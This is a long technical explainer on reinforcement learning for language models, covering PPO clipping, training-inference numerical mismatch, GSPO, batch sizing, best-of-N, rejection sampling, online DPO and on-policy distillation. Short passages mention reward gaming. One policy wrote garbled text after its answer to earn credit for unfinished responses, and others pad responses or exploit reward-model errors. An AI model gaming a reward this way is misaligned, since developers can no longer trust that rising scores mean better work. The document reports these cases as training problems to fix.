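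*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) observed that with a lower discount factor on the reward for correctness, the model quickly gave up on approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. A low factor worked well for a separate penalty on repetition, where the tokens at fault are close to the penalty. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) reports that setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1 made a significant difference when scaling up training. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) says that starting with a discount and gradually removing it isn't practical, partly because the scale of the reward would keep changing.

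Some researchers discount rewards deliberately to make responses shorter. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports shorter solutions to maths problems with no loss of accuracy. However, its results for each model and dataset come from the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy hadn't fallen, so the selection favoured this finding. Stronger discounting could reduce accuracy.

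### Responses cut off at the limit

Every training run sets a maximum response length. A response that reaches it stops mid-sentence, usually before the final answer, so a checker marks it wrong. Training then discourages the reasoning in that response, even if it was sound and needed only another 200 tokens.

One remedy is masking, which leaves cut-off responses out of the update. In *DAPO*, masking raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. The researchers later added a gradual penalty for length. With a limit of 20,480 tokens, a response loses nothing up to 16,384 tokens, half a point at 18,432 and a full point at the limit. The penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. These accuracy figures are a rough guide to what each change contributes, because the researchers added the changes one after another and the test has only 30 problems.

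Masking also has drawbacks. A policy gets no penalty for padding a response until it hits the limit, and the problems that need the longest solutions are the most likely to drop out of training. In Rufus-Air's coding stage, responses grew until 11% to 28% of the rollouts in each step hit the limit of 64,000 tokens. After 23 steps, Chang and colleagues raised the limit to 128,000, and fewer than 0.1% of responses reached it. The training reward had risen from 0.26 to 0.34 under the old limit and reached 0.42 by step 34.

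The model's score on LiveCodeBench had already risen from 67.9% to 74.5% before the change, and it peaked at 75.9% afterwards. No parallel run continued with the old limit, so the last 1.4 points could have come from further training alone. Some of the rise in reward may have come from programs that the policy now had room to finish.

A cut-off response can also be scored too generously. When Tang and colleagues didn't require responses to finish with an end token, their policy gave its answer and then wrote garbled text until it reached the length limit. They fixed this by giving credit only to responses that finished with the token.

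Agents can run out of tool calls as well as tokens. Rufus-Air's search agent scored −0.1 if it used up its budget without answering, slightly less than the 0 for a wrong answer. In the coding-agent stage, some episodes failed for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as a test machine that didn't start. Chang and colleagues removed these episodes before calculating the group's average, because counting them as failures would have distorted every other episode's advantage.

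### Waiting for the slowest rollout

The simplest training loop generates a full batch of rollouts, scores them and then updates the policy. If 15 of 16 rollouts take one minute, the last takes ten, and each has an equal share of the hardware, 84% of the generating capacity goes unused.

Partial rollouts reduce the time spent waiting for long responses. The system stops generating after a set time, updates the policy on the finished responses, and continues the unfinished ones in the next round. This keeps the text already generated, but the beginning and end of a long response may come from different versions of the policy.

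Asynchronous training goes further, with some machines generating responses all the time while others update the policy. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which less hardware sits idle but the policy trains on outdated samples. Outdated samples can make training unstable, as can small errors in token probabilities that build up over a long response. If the system trains on whichever rollouts are ready, short responses arrive first and the early updates contain too many of them.

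Chang and colleagues trained Rufus-Air's reasoning stage synchronously, accepting that long responses would slow down generation for the whole batch. They used a length penalty partly to reduce this delay.

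## What makes training unstable at billions of parameters?

A reinforcement learning run can improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of what it gained. This is partly because a policy of any size generates its own training data, so a mistake in one update affects everything that follows. With large models, developers also keep costs down by generating text and training in separate programs, using low-precision arithmetic, and accepting slightly outdated rollouts, all of which make the updates less accurate.

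### A bad update spoils the next batch

Suppose an overly large update makes the policy end every explanation of a mortgage after one sentence. The rollouts in the next batch are then all one sentence long and get similarly low scores, so training has no fuller explanation to reinforce. If SFT damaged a model in the same way, the next batch would still contain complete demonstrations, and training on them would move the model back toward fuller explanations.

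Mistakes in the reward also carry over from one batch to the next. Zhang, Jia and colleagues warn that a run can continue without reliably improving the model, so a developer can't assume training is working just because it hasn't crashed.

A low learning rate limits the damage by keeping each update small. For most of Rufus-Air's reinforcement learning stages, Chang and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth, a fiftieth of the peak rate in their supervised fine-tuning stage.

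### How PPO limits each update

Generating rollouts is slow, so PPO usually makes several updates with each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the rollouts. PPO tracks the change at each token with a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. Training then maximises

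$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the token's advantage, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range.

Suppose $\epsilon=0.2$ and the token "loan" had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated it and has an advantage of +1. If the first update raises its probability to 0.33, the ratio is 1.1 and the objective is 1.1, so raising the probability further would still increase the objective. At 0.39 the ratio is 1.3, but the objective is capped at 1.2. The token's gradient is then zero, so it contributes nothing to further updates on this batch.

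With an advantage of −1, training stops lowering the token's probability once it falls below 0.24. If the probability has instead risen to 0.39, the minimum selects −1.3 over −1.2, so training continues to lower it. Clipping therefore stops training from going further in the intended direction but still lets it reverse a move in the wrong direction.

The probability of "loan" can still rise well past 0.36, because the limit removes only that token's own push, and updates for other tokens change the same parameters. The limit is also proportional, so a token with a probability of 0.01 loses its push at 0.012, which slows the growth of rare but good choices. For this reason, DAPO and many later recipes set the upper limit further from the starting probability than the lower one.

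In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 of their own runs on maths problems. They counted a run as failed if its entropy fell below 35% of its starting value or rose above 180% of it. With several updates per batch, 23 of 29 runs failed, compared with 8 of 45 with one update per batch. None of the 25 one-update runs that used 1,024 rollouts per update failed. With only one update, every ratio is exactly 1 and clipping never takes effect, so clipping can't have kept those runs stable.

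The runs also differed in their starting models, rewards and length limits. Making more updates per batch usually leaves fewer rollouts for each update, which makes the updates noisier. Eight updates in one pass over 256 rollouts use only 32 rollouts each. Rufus-Air's coding stage also made eight updates per batch, but from 8,192 rollouts, so each update used 1,024, and the reward kept rising. The number of rollouts per update may matter as much as the number of updates.

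### Memory for four models

Classic RLHF with PPO needs a policy, a value model, a reward model and a reference model. Training changes the first two, and the other two stay frozen. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format. A trained one typically takes 16: 2 for the parameter, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. If each model has 70 billion parameters, the total is:

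| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Value model | 16 | 1,120 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 140 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 140 GB |
| All four | | 2,520 GB |

That much memory would fill 32 GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting activations, the intermediate results that the software stores to calculate gradients. SFT needs only the policy, which would fit on 14 GPUs. Dropping the value model, as GRPO does, reduces the total to 1,400 GB, or 18 GPUs.

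Developers have other ways to save memory. A reward model can be much smaller than the policy, and training without a KL penalty needs no reference model. Rufus-Air's eight-billion-parameter reward model needed one eight-GPU machine, while the policy needed eight such machines. Li, Li and colleagues trained a value model, froze it, and used it as both the baseline and the reward. At 70 billion parameters, their method would need 1,260 GB. It averaged 22.1% on the AIME 2026 maths problems late in training, compared with 22.5% for ordinary PPO. But they first had to train the value model on about 560,000 rollouts with checked answers.

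Lack of memory can make training diverge only indirectly, through compromises developers make to save memory, such as generating text at a lower precision than they train in.

### Two programs that disagree

Developers usually generate rollouts with software built for fast text generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, and calculate gradients with software built for training, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs give the same tokens slightly different probabilities, even though they load the same parameters.

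One reason is that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent only the even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. GPUs usually keep running totals at a higher precision, so real errors are smaller, but the two programs still add numbers in different orders. The order can even change within one program, depending on how many responses it is processing at once.

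These errors can add up. Suppose the training program gives every token a log-probability 0.001 higher than the generating program does. The ratio for one token is 1.001, which hardly matters. Over a 10,000-token response, the differences add up to 10, and the ratio for the whole response is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. If the errors were equally likely to be positive or negative, they would typically add up to only about 0.1, and the ratio would be off by about 10%.

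*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured the size of these errors and the harm they do. The average difference was small, but a few tokens differed by almost 1.0 in log-probability. A difference of 1.0 makes the ratio 2.7, which is far outside PPO's usual limits even before the policy has learned anything. In one response, the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program's most likely next token was a colon and line breaks.

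To isolate the effect, the researchers built VeXact, a generating program that matches the training program's probabilities exactly. It uses the same code for each calculation and always adds numbers in the same order, which makes it slower. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with VeXact and with vLLM:

| Generating program | Training reward | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
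| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The two runs differed only in the generating program, which is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can wreck training. Both runs made one update per batch, so the precaution Li, Li and colleagues recommend doesn't always prevent a collapse.

The problem also occurs in smaller models. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, it fell whichever program supplied the old probability in PPO's ratio. When the training program recalculated that probability, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped almost to zero. When the researchers used the probability that vLLM had recorded, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

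Using the recorded probability may not fix the problem, even though it's the one that produced the text. The update still follows the training program's gradient, and a change that makes a token more likely there may not do so in vLLM. In one test early in training, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, while none did with VeXact.

A developer might not notice the problem in time. Two standard estimates of how far the policy had moved stayed close to their values in the healthy run for about 700 steps while the first vLLM run was getting worse.

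*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise, so it isn't a fixed numerical error. The paper proposes cutting the learning rate when the average response length surges, which it treats as an early warning. It reports that this kept training stable and limited the mismatch. This is compatible with the VeXact results, since smaller updates could keep the errors from building up without removing their source.

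### Precision and expert routing

The most direct remedy is to use more precise arithmetic where precision matters most. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 32-bit arithmetic in both programs for the last layer, which produces the token scores. For an eight-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems, this raised the estimated maximum pass rate achievable with more training from 52% to 61%. Two other teams cited in the VeXact paper found that FP16 was more stable than BF16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range.

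Many large models are mixtures of experts, which makes rounding errors more harmful. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. If the router scores two experts 0.501 and 0.499 for the last available place, a small rounding error can reverse their ranking. The token then passes through a different expert, and its probability can change by much more than the rounding error.

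Routing replay prevents this. The system records which experts each token used during generation and sends the token to the same experts during training. Chang and colleagues used it for Rufus-Air because the generating and training programs can choose different experts even at the same precision. It doesn't remove the other numerical differences, which were probably larger than usual in their reasoning and coding stages because the generating program used 8-bit numbers in all but the first three layers, while training used 16-bit numbers.

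### Correcting the ratios

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) makes the ratio less sensitive to individual tokens. It uses one ratio for the whole response and takes the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens:

$$s=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

In a 10,000-token response, one token with a log-probability error of 1.0 changes $s$ by only 0.01%. A consistent error of 0.001 per token multiplies the full ratio by 22,000 but raises $s$ by only 0.1%.

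Because $s$ stays so close to 1, GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range than PPO. In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, the range was 0.999 to 1.002, so a consistent error of 0.001 could take up half the room for increases. The range still allows a lot of learning, since a 10,000-token response reaches the upper limit only when it has become about $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, times as likely. But once a response passes the limit, all its tokens stop contributing to the update.

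Truncated importance weights deal with the mismatch more directly. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 1% and the training program gives it 5%, the token appears in the rollouts only a fifth as often as it should, so multiplying its update by a weight of 5 corrects the average. But a few tokens with very large weights could dominate a batch, so developers cap the weight, for example at 2. Capping makes the updates steadier, but they are no longer exactly right on average.

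*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* reports GRPO experiments that discarded any response whose total mismatch was too large, with and without capping the weights. Combining discarding with capping came closest to the VeXact run. Discarding can throw away useful responses, and without an exact program for comparison, developers have to find the thresholds by trial and error. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, 2026) proposes a cap that tightens as the model's confidence in a token rises. On all three mixture-of-experts models, this cap had the best average over five maths benchmarks among the methods tested. Raising very small weights lowered accuracy.

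Khatri and colleagues compared DAPO's clipped loss with GSPO and with CISPO, which applies capped weights to the plain policy gradient. Under CISPO, a token whose ratio is too high still contributes a limited amount to the gradient instead of nothing. GSPO and CISPO reached a much higher performance ceiling than DAPO's loss, and CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training.

Chang and colleagues used GSPO, routing replay and truncated weights together in Rufus-Air's reasoning stage. They don't report any run that omitted one of the three, so their success supports the combination but doesn't show which parts were necessary.

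### How old can the rollouts be?

In asynchronous training, the policy has already changed by the time its rollouts reach the training program. Khatri and colleagues compared two asynchronous methods. In the first, the system generated enough rollouts for eight updates and then made all eight. In the second, called PipelineRL, it generated text continuously and switched to the new parameters after every update, even in the middle of a response.

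PipelineRL needed much less computation to approach its ceiling, partly because less hardware sat idle. Letting the training program get four or eight updates ahead worked equally well. The paper is inconsistent about whether PipelineRL also raises the ceiling. Its abstract lists PipelineRL among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but according to an appendix, it also affects final performance.

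Much older rollouts can still be useful. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) varied how often a modified version of GRPO generated new rollouts. Results were stable when it did so every 512 to 2,048 updates, and got worse only when it used a single set for all 4,096. In another test on a fixed set of rollouts, a batch size of 32 allowed 1,259 updates and gave an average score of 44.2% on five maths tests. A batch size of 256 allowed fewer updates and gave 41.9%.

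These results seem to conflict with the runs by Li, Li and colleagues that failed after a few updates per batch. The number of updates may be a poor measure of staleness, because a thousand tiny updates may move the policy less than ten large ones. The algorithms also differed, so neither result gives a general limit.

Staleness and numerical mismatch need different treatment. PPO's clipping helps with staleness, which it was designed for and which arises as the policy moves away from the version that generated its rollouts. According to research cited in the VeXact paper, clipping fails against numerical mismatch, which is present before the first update.

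### Larger batches and a KL anchor

Averaging each update over more rollouts makes it less noisy, and four times as many independent rollouts halve the noise. For this reason, Chang and colleagues generated between 4,096 and 8,192 rollouts at a time in Rufus-Air's reasoning and coding stages. The RLHF stage used 3,840, split between two updates.

A larger batch needs a higher learning rate to be efficient. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with eight responses per prompt. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size, so four times the batch meant twice the rate. With this rule, the model learned about the same amount from each response at batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 prompts per update. Because generating many responses at once uses the hardware better,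 larger batches reduced the time to reach a target score by up to 29%. When they doubled the batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the target. At 2,048 prompts and above, the rule no longer worked.

A KL penalty can also steady training. Earlier experiments suggested that it protects against a flawed reward no better than early stopping does, but it can also limit drift in the policy's entropy. In Rufus-Air's search-agent stage, entropy rose from 0.72 to 1.12 without a penalty. With a penalty that tied the policy to the model from the start of the stage, using a coefficient of 0.001, entropy rose gradually to 0.94 while scores on held-out questions improved. If the figures are in nats, the effective number of choices per token rose from about 2.1 to 3.1 without the penalty and to 2.6 with it.

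Chang and colleagues don't report the final score of the run without the anchor, so the anchor's benefit to the model's answers is unclear. Entropy can also be a poor guide to quality. In runs by Khatri and colleagues with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048, entropy followed almost the same path, although the larger batch gave much better results on other tests.

The search-agent stage may have needed a KL penalty more than the others because it used 256 responses per update, the fewest of any Rufus-Air stage, and three times the usual learning rate. The reasoning stage had no KL penalty, and the coding stage had none until late, when it used a coefficient of one in a million. Khatri and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty, including in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

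### Which choices raise the ceiling

That run was part of the largest of these studies, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Khatri and colleagues wanted to separate choices that improve the final result from those that only get there sooner. They fitted this curve to each run's pass rate on held-out maths problems:

$$R=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $C$ is the computation used so far, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. The table shows the fitted values for their final recipe, ScaleRL, and for three changes to it:

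| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, eight-billion-parameter model | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Longer response limit (32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about two points for the ceiling, so all three changes appear to raise it.

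Short experiments can therefore make the wrong batch size look better. According to the fitted curves, after 16,000 GPU-hours the standard run has made 97% of its possible gain, while the run with the larger batch has made only 66%. Smaller batches looked better early on but then fell behind. Some of the larger batch's slow start might be avoidable, since the paper lists a single learning rate, and Li, Wang and colleagues found that larger batches need a higher one.

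When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the 100,000-hour run, it closely predicted the second half. Such predictions work only for stable recipes. Their original recipe, which resembled GRPO, broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were hitting the length limit. With ScaleRL, that share stayed below 5% for most of the run.

When they changed one thing at a time in the original recipe, the loss function and the 32-bit last layer had large effects on the ceiling. Dividing the advantage by its standard deviation made little difference. (Rufus-Air's search agent did better without that division, but its reward came from a noisy AI judge and not from a program.)

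They then reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe. The performance ceiling stayed within the margin of error in every case, and most of the differences were in training speed. Even returning to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training. A choice that keeps a fragile recipe from failing may add little to a sound one, because the other parts already prevent the same failure.

Computing the last layer in 32-bit precision made almost no difference to the eight-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, but it still improved the larger mixture-of-experts model's results. All of these runs used problems with checkable answers. When a reward model scores the answers instead, a more stable recipe can also make the policy better at exploiting the reward model's errors.

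## Which simpler methods give part of the benefit?

RLHF differs from SFT in several ways. The policy generates the responses, a reward model scores them, training makes bad responses less likely, and new responses replace old ones as training continues. A developer can adopt some of these changes without the others, often with far fewer resources.

### Picking the best of several responses

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. When a user asks what a mortgage is, the SFT model writes $N$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat services often use related techniques.

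The reward model scores the best of $N$ responses higher than a fresh one from the same language model up to $N/(N+1)$ of the time, or 94% for $N=16$. The fresh response is equally likely to take any rank among the 17, so it comes first one time in 17.

The method also moves a surprisingly short distance from the original policy. Let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that score no higher than a given one. For a random response, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Picking the best of $N$ makes a response $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely as before, and the average logarithm of that ratio is the KL divergence:

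$$\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ for the winner. At $N=16$ the distance is 1.835 nats, and at $N=256$ it is only 4.55. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this standard formula is an upper bound, which is close to the true distance when the model rarely writes the same response twice. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true distance never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is.

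The main drawback of best-of-N is the computation needed for each request. With $N=16$, a 300-token explanation requires generating about 4,800 tokens and scoring 16 responses. A training run that generates 100,000 responses produces about as many as the 15 extra samples per request add up to over 6,700 requests, so for a popular assistant, training soon takes less computation. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) mentions several attempts to train a policy that matches best-of-N with a single sample.

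Best-of-N uses only the order of a reward model's scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but gives them almost identical scores, best-of-N still picks the best response, but a plain policy gradient provides very little training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse in RLHF than a less accurate one.

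Reward models make mistakes, and a larger $N$ gives them more chances to pick a response they overrate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that best-of-N achieves an optimal win rate if the developer chooses $N$ well and the reward model usually ranks pairs of the language model's typical responses correctly. They also give a variant whose guarantee, unlike that of ordinary best-of-N, doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. A developer using the ordinary method can't find the right $N$ from the reward model's scores, because those scores keep rising with $N$.

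*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared best-of-N with PPO training, using a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model and people's preferences. Judges compared each method's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. PPO won 55.1% of the time, best-of-1,024 won 50.7%, and the SFT model won 44.3%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so PPO's lead over best-of-N isn't very certain. A smaller $N$ might also have done better, since win rates in these experiments eventually fell as optimisation continued.

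### Training on the winners

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning generates the extra samples during training instead of at each use. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model or checker selects the best, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the selected responses with the usual supervised fine-tuning loss.

Fine-tuning a model on its own correct responses is close to reinforcement learning. If correct responses get a reward of 1, wrong ones get 0, and the samples come from the current policy, a single update points in the same direction as REINFORCE without a baseline. The methods differ when the developer keeps training on the same samples after the policy has changed.

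Llama 2 is an early large-scale example of this method. Touvron and colleagues noted that it draws many samples per prompt, while in PPO each sample comes from a policy that earlier updates have already improved. Only their largest model generated samples, and the smaller models trained on the best of them. In one round, they used only the best samples from the previous round, and the new model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier rounds fixed the problem.

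In *AlpacaFarm*, one round of this kind of training won 45.7% of comparisons, barely more than SFT. It has done much better on mathematics with frequent new samples. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems, trained on the correct ones, and repeated the process with the updated policy. The table gives average accuracy on three maths tests:

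| Training | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Correct responses only | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Correct responses only, with PPO's ratios and clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Training on correct responses improved the models faster at first, but the policy's entropy fell quickly and GRPO later did better. Including wrong responses didn't always help. Plain REINFORCE, with a reward of −1 for wrong answers, scored only 24.2% with the Llama model. Xiong and colleagues traced much of the harm to problems where every response was wrong. GRPO ignores these problems because all their responses get the same score.

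The gap was much larger when the samples were drawn only once, from the starting model. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 problems that involve filtering and transforming a range of integers, then computing a result such as the sum or median. GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning both used 19,200 responses. Although Chaudhry tuned the settings only for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on new problems from 67.3% to 69.6%, while GRPO raised it to 78.8%.

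One reason may be that the kept examples come mostly from easy problems. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, 192 attempts at each yield about 173 correct solutions to the first and 10 to the second. In Chaudhry's data, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses. On hard test problems, the starting model scored 29.0%, the model trained with GRPO on the mixed set scored 58.0%, and no model fine-tuned once on correct samples scored above 29.7%.

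Limiting how many solutions each problem contributes to the training data is an easy remedy. When *Aletheia* (2026) used rejection sampling to train models that judge code, keeping at most five correct responses per prompt raised the score from 51.2 to 67.2. But Chaudhry got no improvement from a different kind of selection, which removed problems that the starting model solved in all or none of eight attempts.

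### Comparing fresh responses

Online preference optimisation also uses the bad responses. A reward model ranks the policy's responses, and training teaches the policy to prefer the best to the worst, as online DPO did in the experiment on forum summaries. The updated policy then writes new responses for the reward model to rank. This method keeps DPO's simple loss and needs only two responses in memory for each update, but it ignores the responses ranked between the best and the worst.

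*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* measured how often the responses need replacing. Researchers at Meta trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using a checker for maths and an eight-billion-parameter reward model for chat. In the table, the two chat benchmarks use GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | New policy writes responses | Maths (MATH500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
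|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Replacing the responses during training mattered far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. For maths, replacing them every 100 updates was enough, and the system can write all the responses in parallel between replacements. For chat, that interval made training too unstable with the settings the researchers used.

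The method inherits the reward model's faults. Chat responses tended to get longer during training, so the researchers used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of the model to keep. Training only on chat lowered the maths score to 35.0. When they mixed chat and maths prompts and rewards in one run, the model scored 57.3 on maths and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

*Humanline* (2025) notes that online methods have a higher performance ceiling but need more computation and training time and are less stable. Swamy and colleagues found an advantage with just one fresh batch of data, so a developer can get some of the benefit without a fully online system.

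### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation replaces the reward model with a stronger language model, called the teacher. The policy, or student, writes a response. The teacher reads it and calculates the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. Each token then gets the reward

$$r_t=\log\frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

where $q_t$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p_t$ is the student's. Suppose the student begins "The bank rents" and gave "rents" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher gives it 0.001. That token gets a reward of −5.3. If both models then give the next word a probability of 0.9, that word gets zero, although it continues a false statement.

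The feedback is therefore much more specific than one score for the whole response. SFT on the teacher's writing gives equally detailed feedback, but on text that the student might never produce. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which the student answered with arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. Grading by the teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them.

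On-policy distillation takes little compute because the teacher model processes the response in one pass and doesn't have to generate any text. Thinking Machines cites results from the Qwen3 technical report for a model that initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation from the same starting model raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Those hours don't include training the teacher.

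In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a copy of the original model through distillation. The copy caught up in roughly a seventh to a tenth of the steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation, because it only had to learn a strategy that reinforcement learning had already found.

A student trained this way can't be expected to surpass its teacher. The rewards over a response add up, on average, to minus the KL divergence from student to teacher. That average is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher is wrong about mortgages, the student gets a higher reward for copying the error than for correcting it.

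Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that a higher-scoring teacher can be useless. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two teachers of similar ability. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to the first teacher, a version of the same small model that had been through reinforcement learning. It didn't improve at all with the second, a seven-billion-parameter model from its own family that scored slightly higher than the first.

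They then used the small reinforcement-trained model as the student and the seven-billion-parameter model as its teacher. The student lost its gains from reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored higher. Li and colleagues concluded that a teacher needs abilities the student's training hasn't covered, and ways of reasoning similar enough for the student to learn from. When the reasoning styles differed too much, they got better results by first fine-tuning the student on 200,000 of the teacher's responses.

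Long responses are another weakness, because the teacher has to judge text increasingly unlike its own. Li and colleagues let a teacher take over partly written solutions. When it took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best with responses of at most 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable at 10,000 or more.

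Most versions also reward each token without considering what it leads to. An opening that both models rate as likely is not penalised, even if the student usually goes wrong two sentences later. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls this approach myopic and contrasts it with optimising the whole response, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the teacher's log-ratios as the reward. Thinking Machines tried taking later tokens into account and saw no improvement.

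### Four choices instead of two

"SFT or RLHF?" combines four questions that a developer can answer separately:

| Method | Who writes the responses? | Who judges them? | Do bad ones count? | How often are they renewed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | Whoever selects the examples | No | Rarely |
| Best-of-N | The unchanged policy | Reward model | Only as rejects | At every use |
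| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The policy | Reward model or checker | No | Once or in rounds |
| Ordinary DPO | Often an earlier model | People or an AI judge | Yes | Never |
| Online DPO | The policy | Reward model or checker | Yes | Every few updates |
| On-policy distillation | The policy | Teacher, token by token | Yes | Every batch |
| RLHF with PPO | The policy | Reward model | Yes | Every batch |

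Training a model on examples it wrote itself doesn't achieve much on its own. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own unfiltered responses, and the model's instruction following got worse. They suggest this may happen because random differences in each batch change the model slightly, after which the old responses no longer come from the current version.

Adding human judgement may not be enough either. *AlpacaFarm* also fine-tuned its SFT model on the preferred response in each human comparison. The model had written these responses itself and people had chosen them, but the training did not use the rejected responses or collect new ones. The model's win rate fell from 44.3% to 37.9%, while PPO reached 55.1% with a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

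Who wrote the examples can matter less when there are many of them and they are close to the policy's own style, as Hou and colleagues found with responses from a model trained by reinforcement learning. The benefit of using bad responses is harder to separate from the benefit of renewing the samples. On the 73 problems that the starting model sometimes solved, Chaudhry repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning for three rounds with fresh samples, which recovered 3.2 points of GRPO's 10.9-point lead. The other 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers or from its drawing fresh samples 300 times instead of three. Training only on correct answers, but renewing them as often as GRPO does, would help to tell these explanations apart.
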